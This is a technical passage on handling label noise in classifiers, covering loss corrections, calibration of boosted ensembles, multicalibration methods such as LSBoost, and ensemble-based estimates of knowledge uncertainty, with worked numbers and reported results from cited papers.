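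The correction works for any loss and any model, since the expected corrected loss on noisy labels equals the expected ordinary loss on clean ones. With log loss, the best output for our input is therefore 0.7 again. For a symmetric loss, the correction only rescales and shifts the values, which also shows why those losses need no correction.

With log loss, the corrected loss simplifies to ln(1 + exp(-m)) - qm/(1-2q). It is convex, but Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply because it falls below zero, like the unhinged loss. On their four points with the exact noisy distribution, a booster that minimises the corrected loss is in effect minimising log loss on clean labels, and it eventually classifies all four points correctly.

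On a finite dataset, the negative values can make training unstable. As the model's output for a recorded positive approaches 1, the loss on the other label grows without limit, and the corrected loss goes to minus infinity. In the exact distribution, copies of the same input with flipped labels prevent this. If an input occurs only once, nothing offsets its negative loss, and a flexible model can keep lowering the total loss indefinitely by becoming more certain of each recorded label. The correction also amplifies random variation in the sample more as the noise increases. The coefficients on the two losses grow in size from 1.33 and 0.33 at q = 0.2 to 3 and 2 at q = 0.4.

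### Forward correction

In 2017, Patrini and colleagues popularised an alternative called forward correction. It leaves the loss unchanged and adds the noise to the model's prediction during training. With q = 0.2, the model estimates the clean probability as u, training converts this to 0.2 + 0.6u, and log loss compares the result with the recorded label. Log loss is lowest when the converted value equals the noisy probability. For our input, 0.2 + 0.6u = 0.62, so u = 0.7. At test time, one uses u directly.

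The converted probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss on one example is between 0.22 and 1.61. If the model gives a recorded label a 0.01 probability of being correct, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is only 0.03, compared with 0.99 for ordinary log loss. Unlike backward correction, this loss is never negative, but it is no longer convex in the score.

Neither correction stops a model from memorising labels. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that, for a network able to fit the whole training set, training through the true noise rates may be equivalent to training with ordinary log loss. In the two-class case, if an input occurs once with a positive label, the loss is lowest at u = 1, where 0.2 + 0.6u is largest, whether the label is right or wrong. Both corrections give correct probabilities only if the model pools many similar examples, so they still need limits on model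 size or training time.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the hard labels 1 and 0 with softer targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1. It is closely related to backward correction. In gradient boosting with log loss, each tree fits the target minus the current probability, and both methods only change the target:

| Method | Target for a recorded positive | Target for a recorded negative |
|---|---|---|
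| Ordinary log loss | 1 | 0 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction, q = 0.2 | 1.33 | -0.33 |

Smoothing moves the targets closer together, the opposite of backward correction. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal output is 0.1 + 0.8 times the noisy probability, the same as if another 10% of the labels had flipped. For our input with q = 0.2, the output falls from 0.62 to about 0.60, further from the clean probability of 0.70.

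Smoothing may still help a model that overfits by memorising labels, because it reduces overconfidence. If the trees can isolate a single positive example, its probability stops rising at 0.9 under smoothing but approaches 1 under ordinary log loss. Under backward correction, the target minus the probability never falls below 0.33, so every new tree pushes the score up. If a model has instead learned the noisy probabilities, smoothing makes it even more underconfident.

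### Where the noise rate comes from

The most direct way to estimate q is to have reliable people check a random batch of labels. If 80 out of 400 are wrong, the estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.02. If that estimate were off by two standard errors, the correction would turn a clean probability of 0.90 into 0.85 or 0.96.

We can also estimate q from the noisy data alone if some inputs are certain to be positive. Such inputs are labelled positive with probability 1-q, so one minus the highest probability that a well-fitted model gives to any input is an estimate of q. This estimate is accurate only if the model's probabilities are. An overfitted model whose highest output is 0.99 would give an estimate of 1%, whatever the true noise rate is.

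Without such an assumption, the data can't determine q. Suppose the noisy probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8. They could come from clean probabilities between 0 and 1 with 20% noise, from clean probabilities between 0.125 and 0.875 with 10% noise, or from perfect labels on a task where neither class is ever more than 80% likely. We could only conclude that q is at most 0.2. Charoenphakdee and colleagues call the corresponding problem in their more general setting a bottleneck, because it has no unique solution without restrictive conditions.

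The effect of a wrong estimate is easy to calculate. If a model learns the noisy probability exactly and we correct it with an assumed rate r, the result is (noisy probability - r)/(1-2r), limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a true rate of 0.2:

| Clean probability | Noisy probability | Corrected with r = 0.1 | Corrected with r = 0.2 | Corrected with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
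| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Underestimating the noise leaves the model underconfident, though less so than without any correction. Overestimating it is more dangerous. With r = 0.3, the model predicts a probability of 1 for every input whose clean probability is above 0.83, and a single negative example among those inputs makes the log loss on clean labels infinite.

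None of these errors moves a probability across 0.5, so accuracy doesn't reveal them. With class-dependent noise, a wrong estimate of the noise can also change the predicted class. In the earlier example where annotators miss 30% of positives, someone who assumes the labels are perfect would classify some inputs as negative even though they are more likely to be positive.

A correct average rate isn't enough if the noise depends on the input. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones, with equal numbers of each, and we correct everything with r = 0.2. A sharp photograph with a clean probability of 0.9 gets a corrected probability of 1, while a blurred one with the same clean probability gets 0.77. Estimating a separate rate for each group would fix this, but it requires checked labels from both. With enough checked labels, we could also skip the noise model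 and refit the probabilities on them, as Liu and colleagues did with their random forests.

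## Are the probabilities of a boosted ensemble calibrated?

The probabilities of a boosted ensemble are often poorly calibrated, even when all the labels are correct, because boosting in practice can end up far from an ideal fit. They can be too cautious or too extreme, depending on how we compute them from the votes.

### Two opposite distortions

One way to get a probability is to divide the total vote for the positive label by the total of all votes, which gives the normalised vote. Another is to use the logistic conversion 1/(1 + exp(-2F(x))) from the first section, which Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani derived in 2000.

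Suppose an ensemble has 100 base classifiers, each with a weighted error of 0.4 and therefore a vote weight of 0.203. If 65 of them predict "positive" for an input, the normalised vote is 0.65. The score F is (65 − 35) × 0.203, or about 6.1, which the logistic conversion turns into a probability of 0.999995, so at least one of the two probability estimates must be badly wrong.

The normalised vote tends to be too close to one half. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana followed boosted decision trees for 1,024 rounds and found that the normalised votes moved away from 0 and 1 as training went on, collecting on either side of 0.5. On seven of their eight problems, the final values didn't approach 0 or 1. This happens because boosting gives almost no weight to an easy example once its margin is large, so later classifiers can get it wrong with little effect on their weighted error. The share of votes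 for its correct label then falls, while the share for the correct labels of hard examples rises.

When the base learner is strong, the logistic conversion instead gives probabilities that are too extreme. If the ensemble fits every training label, doubling all the votes doubles every margin and lowers the exponential loss, so nothing keeps the scores from growing. The converted probabilities then approach 0 and 1, and the ensemble becomes almost certain of the flipped training labels too. Training on log loss doesn't prevent this, because that loss also keeps falling as the margins grow. Stumps usually can't fit every training label, so their scores stay more moderate.

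### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both common repairs leave the ensemble unchanged and learn a function that maps its output to a probability.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for another kind of classifier, fits an S-shaped curve to the normalised vote f:

probability = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)).

Platt scaling converts an ensemble's vote f into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)), where A and B are fitted to minimise log loss on a set of labelled examples. With A = -10 and B = 5, a vote of 0.65 becomes 0.82 and a vote of 0.8 becomes 0.95. To reduce overfitting, the method replaces the targets 1 and 0 with slightly softer ones, which are 0.955 and 0.012 when there are 20 positive and 80 negative examples.

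Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher vote never means a lower probability. It sorts the examples by vote and uses each label as its initial estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two and averages them. For example, if the labels sorted by vote are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so the estimates become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

Both repairs need examples that the ensemble didn't train on. An ensemble that fits its training set perfectly gives every recorded positive a higher vote than every recorded negative, so isotonic regression on those examples would output only 0 and 1. To avoid giving up training data, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana split it into three parts, boosted on two, collected the votes on the third, and repeated this so that each part was held out once.

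The table shows their average log loss on test data over the eight problems. The values appear to use base-2 logarithms, so a model that always predicts 50% would score 1.

| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised vote | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| Logistic conversion | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

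The logistic conversion needs no held-out data and is almost as good as the two repairs for stumps, but for full trees it is worse than the raw vote. In telling the first half of the alphabet from the second, it raised the loss of boosted trees from 0.39 to 0.53, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.15. Boosting full trees on log loss also did poorly, even though Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tried many numbers of rounds. XGBoost and similar libraries also use log loss, but with smaller trees and smaller steps, so their probabilities may be better than this result suggests.

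The better calibration method depends on how much held-out data there is. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 examples, because isotonic regression is more flexible and overfits more easily.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also compared boosting with independent ensembles. Of the ten methods they tried, random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before recalibration. After recalibration on 1,000 held-out examples, boosted trees had the lowest squared error and log loss of all. Bagged trees hardly changed, because they were already well calibrated. Recalibration can therefore correct boosting's poor calibration, but it depends on the held-out labels, and this study added no noise to them.

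### When the held-out labels are wrong too

If the held-out labels are noisy too, both repairs move the ensemble's probabilities towards those of the noisy labels, as temperature scaling does. If the noise is symmetric and q is known, we can then invert the noise formula to estimate the clean probabilities.

Platt scaling also fits an S-shaped curve that always approaches 0 and 1, but with 20% noise, the noisy probability can't go below 0.2 or above 0.8. The curve can't level off at those limits, so even its estimates of the noisy probabilities will be somewhat wrong. A flipped label on an easy example also acts as an outlier, and *Probability Calibration Trees* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work showing that outliers strongly affect both calibration methods.

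### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Liu and colleagues proposed LWCal for when the noise rate is unknown and there are no clean labels. It fits an isotonic regression to held-out examples, giving less weight to those whose recorded labels contradict the model more strongly. An example whose log loss equals the median gets a weight of 0.5. Examples with lower losses get more, and those with much higher losses get as little as 0.05.

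They tested it on the same nine datasets as before, with clean test labels but noise in the held-out labels as well as the training labels. Half of the runs used symmetric noise, and the other half flipped positives more often than negatives. These are the averages for random forests:

| Noise | ECE: no repair | ECE: isotonic | ECE: LWCal | Log loss: no repair | Log loss: isotonic | Log loss: LWCal |
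|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.298 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.279 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 | 0.479 | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.700 |

LWCal was better than ordinary isotonic regression up to 30% label noise, but at 40% it was worse than no recalibration. Platt scaling raised the average log loss from 0.438 to 0.457, so standard recalibration can make probabilities worse when it is fitted to noisy labels.

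LWCal also did poorly when annotators missed positives more often than they labeled negatives as positive. It reduced the ECE from 0.185 to 0.146 but raised the log loss from 0.428 to 0.450. For such cases, Liu and colleagues offer a variant that starts mixing LWCal's output with the original probability when 29% of held-out labels contradict the model, and uses only the original probability from 41% on. This variant lowered the log loss to 0.410.

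The benefit was smaller for boosting. With gradient boosting and 20% to 30% noise, LWCal lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.117, but the log loss fell only from 0.461 to 0.457. The variant lowered the log loss to 0.441, while ordinary isotonic regression raised it to 0.471.

LWCal has a weakness that is partly hidden in these averages. It treats a contradiction between a label and the model's prediction as a sign that the label is wrong, but some inputs are ambiguous. Suppose the median loss is 0.3, the median deviation from it is 0.2, and the model correctly outputs 0.7 for a large group of inputs. Even if all the labels are right, the positive examples get a weight of about 0.45 and the negative ones 0.05, so the weighted regression returns about 0.95 instead of 0.7. Training with absolute error has a similar effect. The effect does little damage on tasks where most inputs clearly belong to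 one class, which is probably true of several of the nine datasets, such as those for recognising digits and wines. On a synthetic dataset with many weakly informative inputs, LWCal raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.166.

### Using several labels for each example

Collecting several labels for the same examples can reveal the noise rate, which collecting more examples with one label each doesn't. If two annotators make independent mistakes on 20% of examples, they agree on 68%, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they never made mistakes, they would agree on every example, even if the model couldn't predict the labels from its inputs. Agreement between annotators therefore helps to separate label noise from the uncertainty that would remain even if every label were correct.

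Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use this idea to recalibrate a finished model. For each annotator, let a be the chance of marking a true negative as positive, and b the chance of marking a true positive as positive. They replace each recorded label with

corrected label = (recorded label - a)/(b - a).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes -0.14. The average corrected label in a bin of predictions then equals the true share of positives, apart from sampling error. For symmetric noise, the corrected labels are the same as the targets in backward correction. One can use them to estimate the ECE on clean labels, to fit a Platt curve, or to set each bin's probability to its average corrected label.

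If a and b are unknown, one can estimate them from the pattern of agreement among three or more annotators. With two annotators, one also has to split the examples by the model's score into two groups with different shares of positives. Both methods assume that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. They also require an assumption that distinguishes the two classes, for instance that a given annotator labels truly positive examples as positive more often than truly negative ones.

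Hanada and Futami tested this on four datasets with two to four simulated annotators. They trained six kinds of model on the original labels, none of them boosted, and recalibrated each model using only the simulated annotations. The table shows the average ECE measured on the original labels:

| Dataset | No repair | Platt, averaged labels | Platt, corrected labels | Bins, averaged labels | Bins, corrected labels |
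|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Fitting the averaged labels made calibration worse in almost every case, while correcting the labels first improved it substantially. Temperature scaling was less reliable. On MEPS, a health survey dataset, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.107 to 0.121 even with corrected labels.

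The simulated annotators satisfied the method's assumptions, which real ones may not. Hanada and Futami therefore also used photographs that three people had each labelled, grouping the labels into animals and vehicles. When recalibrated to the averaged human labels, the model scored better against those labels but worse against the reference labels. Recalibrating to the corrected labels did the opposite. These results are encouraging, but they come from one easy task, and the five runs shared the same held-out images.

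The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that annotators' mistakes are independent and equally common at every score. For example, several annotators may make the same mistake on a blurred photograph. Their agreement makes them seem more accurate than they are, so the method would underestimate the noise and leave the probabilities too close to one half.

### Boosting as a way to produce calibration

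Boosting can also be used to correct a model's calibration. Platt scaling and isotonic regression apply the same correction function to every input, so they can miss errors that cancel across groups. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, but on 60% of those days at the coast and 80% inland. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but too high at the coast and too low inland.

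Leathart and colleagues address this by growing a decision tree on the inputs and fitting a separate Platt curve in each leaf. Across 32 datasets, this gave lower squared error on average than either global correction. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a fairness condition, is stricter. It requires calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Among the members of each group who receive a given prediction v, the average outcome should be close to v.

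Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, give a simple algorithm called LSBoost:

1. Round the current predictions to a fixed grid of values.
2. For each value on the grid, take the examples with that prediction and fit a simple model to their outcomes, minimising squared error.
3. Replace the old predictions with those of the simple models and round again.
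4. Stop when a round reduces the overall squared error by less than a set amount.

In the rain example, step 2 takes all the days with a 70% forecast. A model that can tell the coast from inland predicts 60% and 80% instead, which lowers the squared error by 0.01. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that if a group has a calibration error at some predicted value, a simple model can reduce the squared error there. Once no simple model can reduce the error at any predicted value, the predictor is multicalibrated for all the groups that the simple models can represent.

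LSBoost needs at most 2/α rounds if the functions that define the groups stay between -1 and 1. The tolerance α limits an average of squared errors, so it must be very small to protect small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the examples at every predicted value and its predictions are all off by 10 percentage points, it adds only (0.1 × 0.1)², or 0.0001, to that average. To rule out such an error, α must be below 0.0001, and the bound then allows 20,000 rounds and a grid of 20,000 values. Real data may need far fewer rounds, but small groups still need many examples.

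LSBoost approaches the best possible probabilities if we further assume that one of the simple models beats a constant on any subset of the data where some predictor does. Unlike AdaBoost, LSBoost never increases an example's weight. It fits each simple model to a subset of the examples with their original labels, so a wrong label can't dominate a subset merely because earlier models disagreed with it. A wrong label can still have a large effect in a small subset.

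### Avoiding the rounding

Repeated rounding is a practical problem because each grid value needs enough examples. *MCGrad*, a method in production at Meta, instead runs gradient-boosted trees repeatedly. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) analyse this kind of method, in which each new model receives the previous prediction as an extra input. A tree could then learn a rule such as "if the prediction is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the place is on the coast, subtract 0.1". They prove that the final predictions are multicalibrated after a single rounding at the end, if the models can represent such rules. The approach doesn't necessarily need less data, because the richer models are harder to learn.

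The evidence is mixed on whether multicalibration is worth the extra work. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that its multicalibration method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests at Meta. But Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary methods such as isotonic regression sometimes gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a multicalibration algorithm. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that post-processing usually helped, although some models had little error left to remove.

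### What multicalibration means with noisy labels

LSBoost guarantees multicalibration to the recorded labels, including any noise in them. If the noise is symmetric with a known rate q, reversing the noise formula for every prediction makes the predictor multicalibrated to the true labels, because the noise changes the average outcome in every group in the same way. This reversal also multiplies any remaining error by 1/(1-2q), which is 1.67 at q = 0.2.

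If the noise differs between groups, multicalibration can reproduce the annotators' bias. In the earlier example, 10% of the labels are wrong for sharp photographs and 30% for blurred ones. At a clean probability of 0.9, the noisy probability is 0.82 for sharp photographs and 0.66 for blurred ones. An ordinary calibrated predictor could predict 0.74 for both groups, which is too low but the same for both. A multicalibrated predictor has to predict each group's noisy probability, and an audit using the same labels would not detect the problem.

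Futami and Ishida (2026) note in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* that earlier multicalibration methods assume correct labels, and they propose a boosting algorithm that doesn't need them. It works with indirect data, such as a set of known positives plus a set of unlabelled examples. In each round, it uses these data to estimate the true calibration error of every group and shifts the predictions of a group whose estimated error is too large. The method also covers noisy labels if the labelling errors depend only on the true class, because the examples recorded as positive and those recorded as negative can then be treated as two mixtures of the true classes.

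On four tabular datasets, the estimated errors were mostly close to those computed from clean labels. The corrections often reduced the true error, especially for models trained on indirect data, because those started out worse. They sometimes failed to help, as did the same algorithm with clean labels. To use the method, one must know the share of positives in the population or the proportions of the mixtures, which Futami and Ishida name as one of its main limitations.

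## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal what it does not know?

We can estimate knowledge uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce, from the disagreement among an ensemble's members. This requires a measure that separates knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard measure uses entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = -p ln p - (1-p) ln(1-p).

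With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its two-class maximum of 0.693 nats at p = 0.5. Malinin and colleagues use it to split an ensemble's uncertainty as follows:

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction - average entropy of the members' predictions.

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members is the estimate of data uncertainty.

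Suppose an ensemble has two members and both predict 0.7. The total uncertainty and each member's entropy are all 0.611 nats, so the knowledge uncertainty is zero. If the members instead predict 0.95 and 0.45, the average prediction is still 0.7 and the total uncertainty is still 0.611 nats. But the members' entropies are now 0.199 and 0.688, which average 0.443, leaving 0.168 nats of knowledge uncertainty.

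*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the name "knowledge uncertainty" suits this difference when someone will deploy a single member and doesn't know which one is best. If they deploy the average instead, they don't have to pick a member, and the disagreement is just part of the average's entropy.

### Label noise can shrink disagreement or widen it

If 20% of labels flip at random and each member learns the noisy probabilities, the predictions of 0.95 and 0.45 become 0.77 and 0.47. Knowledge uncertainty falls from 0.168 to 0.049 nats, although the members differ for the same reasons as before. A system that sends every input above 0.1 nats to a human would no longer send this one.

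An approximation from Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, helps explain the size of the drop. With two classes, it reduces to

knowledge uncertainty ≈ v/(2m(1-m)),

where m is the members' average prediction and v is the variance of their predictions. Symmetric noise multiplies v by (1-2q)², which is 0.36 at q = 0.2. It also moves m towards one half, which makes the denominator larger. The second effect is strongest for predictions near 0 or 1, so noise can change which inputs look most uncertain:

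| Members' predictions | Knowledge uncertainty | After 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.168 | 0.049 |
| 1.00 and 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.009 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.046 | 0.016 |

The pair in the third row has more knowledge uncertainty than the pair in the fourth when labels are clean, but less when they are noisy. If q is known, we can avoid this reversal by inverting the noise formula for each member's prediction before computing the entropies.

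Noise also limits how large the disagreement can get. If all predictions stay between q and 1-q, disagreement is largest when half of the members predict q and the other half predict 1-q. The maximum is 0.193 nats at q = 0.2 and 0.020 at q = 0.4, compared with 0.693 without noise.

With few data, random flips instead make the members disagree more, because each member's estimate depends more on which labels happened to flip. Suppose each member estimates a probability from its own 20 labels. If the clean probability is 0.95, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 20% noise, their mean falls to 0.77 and their standard deviation rises to 0.09. However, the entropy measure hardly changes. The variance of such an estimate is m(1-m)/20, so the approximation gives 1/40, or 0.025 nats, with or without noise.

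The entropy measure of knowledge uncertainty rises when the members memorise individual labels. For example, a bagged ensemble of fully grown trees may be trained on an example whose label was flipped to negative, although all its neighbours are positive. About 63% of the trees have this example in their sample and predict "negative" there, and the other 37% predict "positive". Each tree gives its prediction a probability of 1, so the estimated data uncertainty is zero and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.66 nats, close to the maximum. With the correct label, all the trees would have agreed, so the labelling mistake shows up entirely as knowledge uncertainty. This fits Dietterich's evidence that bagged trees became more varied as he added noise.

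### Why the trees in a boosted model are not separate opinions

Each of the hundreds of trees in a boosted model corrects the sum of the trees before it, so disagreement among them doesn't show how uncertain the model is. Suppose 70% of the recorded labels in some region are positive, and the trees so far give a probability of 0.75. With log loss, the next tree fits an average target of -0.05 there, so its output is slightly negative. This means that the current score is a little too high, not that the label is likely to be negative.

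Disagreement among AdaBoost's base classifiers is no more useful, even though they output labels. The reweighting pushes each classifier to differ from the one before it. The decomposition would also count all the disagreement as knowledge uncertainty, because each classifier outputs a label without a probability. An input with 65 of 100 equal votes for "positive" would get 0.65 nats of knowledge uncertainty, even if the model had trained on thousands of inputs exactly like it.

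### Ensembles of boosted models

Malinin and colleagues therefore treat a whole boosted model as one member, and compare three ways of producing several of them.

One simple method trains ten models with different random seeds and fits each new tree to a random part of the training data. This makes the models differ, but nothing guarantees that the size of their disagreement reflects how uncertain they should be.

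Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting is designed to provide such a guarantee. In every round, it adds random noise to the targets that the new tree fits and shrinks the existing model slightly before adding the tree. With the right settings and enough rounds, the finished models are random draws from the Bayesian posterior, which gives each possible model a probability based on how well it explains the recorded labels and how plausible it was beforehand. But with the ordinary log loss, the posterior treats the recorded labels as correct. For an input whose clean probability is 0.95 and noisy probability is 0.77, the predictions of all the draws approach 0.77 with plenty of data, so their disagreement approaches zero.

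Ten models take ten times as much computation as one. A "virtual" ensemble avoids this by using earlier stages of a single Langevin model as its members. Malinin and colleagues trained one model with 1,000 trees and took every 50th stage from the second half of training, which gave ten members. Computing all ten predictions takes no longer than computing the full model's prediction, because each member's score is a partial sum already calculated along the way. However, the members share most of their trees, so they have similar errors.

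The paper tested whether the uncertainty estimates could find the model's own errors and detect unusual inputs. The first test used a score on which 100 is a perfect ranking of errors and 0 is random. The second used the area under the ROC curve, here in percent, so 50 is guessing. These are our averages of the published results over eight classification datasets:

| Signal | Finding errors | Detecting unusual inputs |
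|---|---|---|
| One model, total uncertainty | 60 | 59 |
| Ten subsampled models, total uncertainty | 60 | 64 |
| Ten subsampled models, knowledge uncertainty | 48 | 92 |
| Ten Langevin models, knowledge uncertainty | 47 | 91 |
| Virtual ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 31 | 84 |

The total uncertainty of ten models was no better at finding errors than that of one model, and the two differed by at most one point on every dataset. Malinin and colleagues suggest this is because a boosted model is already an ensemble, and because knowledge uncertainty is so small compared with data uncertainty that adding it changes little.

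Knowledge uncertainty was far better at detecting unusual inputs. On KDD-Appetency, a customer dataset, a single model scored 29, so it was usually more certain about the unusual inputs than about the ordinary ones. Disagreement among ten subsampled models scored 90. Virtual ensembles were less dependable. On one dataset they scored 67, compared with 87 for the total uncertainty of a single Langevin model. On ten regression datasets they averaged 56, compared with 79 for ten subsampled models.

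The unusual inputs in this test were easy to recognise because they came from unrelated datasets, with categories filled in at random. For example, a model of customer behaviour might receive measurements from medical scans. Real changes in the data are usually subtler. The paper also shows why trees can miss some unusual inputs. Outside the range of the training data, a tree gives the same prediction as at the nearest edge, so if all the models agree at the edge, they also agree far beyond it.

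None of these tests added label noise, but one synthetic experiment comes close. Each input was one of 81 combinations of two categorical features, and the target was a number whose random noise varied between combinations. Some combinations had no training examples and the rest had 1,000 each. Disagreement among ten Langevin models identified the empty combinations perfectly, so the varying noise did not obscure the difference when data was plentiful. On a harder problem with continuous inputs and three classes, some disagreement also appeared along the class boundaries, probably because each model placed its splits slightly differently.

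A later paper, *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova, 2022), creates variety among the models more directly. Each model starts from a random function, uses boosting to fit the difference between the labels and that function, and then adds the function back. Boosting largely cancels the random function where there are training data, but the function remains elsewhere, so the models differ there. The paper reports better detection of unusual inputs than with the earlier ensembles, but its analysis covers only squared error on numeric targets.

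NGBoost, another boosting method from 2020, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for a numeric target instead of a single number. The standard deviation describes how much the targets vary around the prediction, which is data uncertainty. A single NGBoost model provides no disagreement to measure, so it can predict a small standard deviation for an input unlike any in its training data. *probly* (2026) notes that HetNet, a neural-network classifier that learns how label noise varies with the input, doesn't explicitly model knowledge uncertainty either.

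### Different seeds or different data?

The networks in a neural ensemble usually differ only in their random seed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which every network has the same design and trains on the same data. Bagging also varies the training data.

Bagging gives more warning about isolated wrong labels than changing only the random seed. If ten networks with different seeds all memorise the same flipped label, they agree on the wrong answer at that input, so the measured knowledge uncertainty is zero. In the bagged ensemble above, a flipped label caused strong disagreement because over a third of the trees had never trained on it. However, each member of a bagged ensemble has fewer distinct examples to learn from.

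Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing methods measure only part of a model's epistemic uncertainty. A trained model depends on both the randomness of the training procedure and the sample of data it was trained on. Many methods vary only the training randomness, so disagreement among their models indicates how much a prediction would change with another seed, but not how much it would change if different labels had been collected.

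### Tests with flipped labels

If the decomposition worked perfectly, adding label noise would raise the estimate of data uncertainty and leave knowledge uncertainty alone, while removing training data would do the reverse. In a test of this idea, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained ensembles of ten networks from different seeds. They randomised between 0% and 100% of the labels in one experiment and kept between 1% and 100% of the training data in another. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the resulting loss of accuracy. Both correlations below should be zero:

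| Dataset | Knowledge estimate, as noise lowers accuracy | Data estimate, as lack of data lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.31 | -0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.56 | -0.76 |
| Wine (chemical measurements) | 0.70 | -0.84 |
| Brain signals | 0.93 | -0.97 |

The ensembles' estimates of data uncertainty tracked noise, with correlations of at least 0.93 on all four datasets. But noise also raised their estimates of knowledge uncertainty, most consistently on the two small datasets, Wine and the brain signals. This may be because flipped labels mainly add disagreement when data are scarce, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the correlation between estimated knowledge uncertainty and the loss of accuracy from noise was only 0.015, in a single run with three networks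 and four noise levels.

The negative correlations are a separate problem. With less training data, the estimate of data uncertainty fell even though the labels were no cleaner, probably because networks trained on few examples overfit and become overconfident in their individual predictions. The estimate is computed from the members' predicted probabilities, so it is too low whenever the members are overconfident.

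In another test, de Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and checked whether the ensemble was more uncertain about examples of that class. On CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70 for knowledge uncertainty and 0.69 for data uncertainty, and on Wine it was 0.95 and 0.98. Knowledge uncertainty therefore had no clear advantage, although it should be the better signal for this task. Its large advantage in the experiments on boosted models may be partly due to how different those unusual inputs were from the training data.

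Toure and Stephens obtained better results with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over the network's weights and draw the ensemble's members from it. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and divided the percentage change in the knowledge estimate by the percentage change in the data estimate. A ratio of zero means perfect separation. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the ratio's absolute value never exceeded 0.04, so if the data estimate doubled, the knowledge estimate would change by at most 4%.

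This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlations that de Jong and colleagues found. A correlation measures how regularly two quantities move together, so a knowledge estimate that rose by only 1% could still have a correlation of 1 with the noise. The size of the change matters more for a system that acts when the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold.

Both papers found much worse separation in models that start from pretrained networks, as many current systems do. When Toure and Stephens kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a Bayesian final part on CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. They attribute the worse separation to the training method, but the pretrained network also had a different design from the one they trained from scratch. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the networks hardly disagreed, and the little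 disagreement between them had a correlation above 0.9 with the label noise.

A shared starting point probably makes the members too similar. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a comparable effect, without label noise, in networks that predict a robot's movements. An ensemble of separately trained networks was about half as overconfident as one whose members shared most of their layers, but its uncertainty estimates were still too small by a factor of 5.2. Its 68% intervals contained the true value 15% of the time.

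### When every member learns the same mistake

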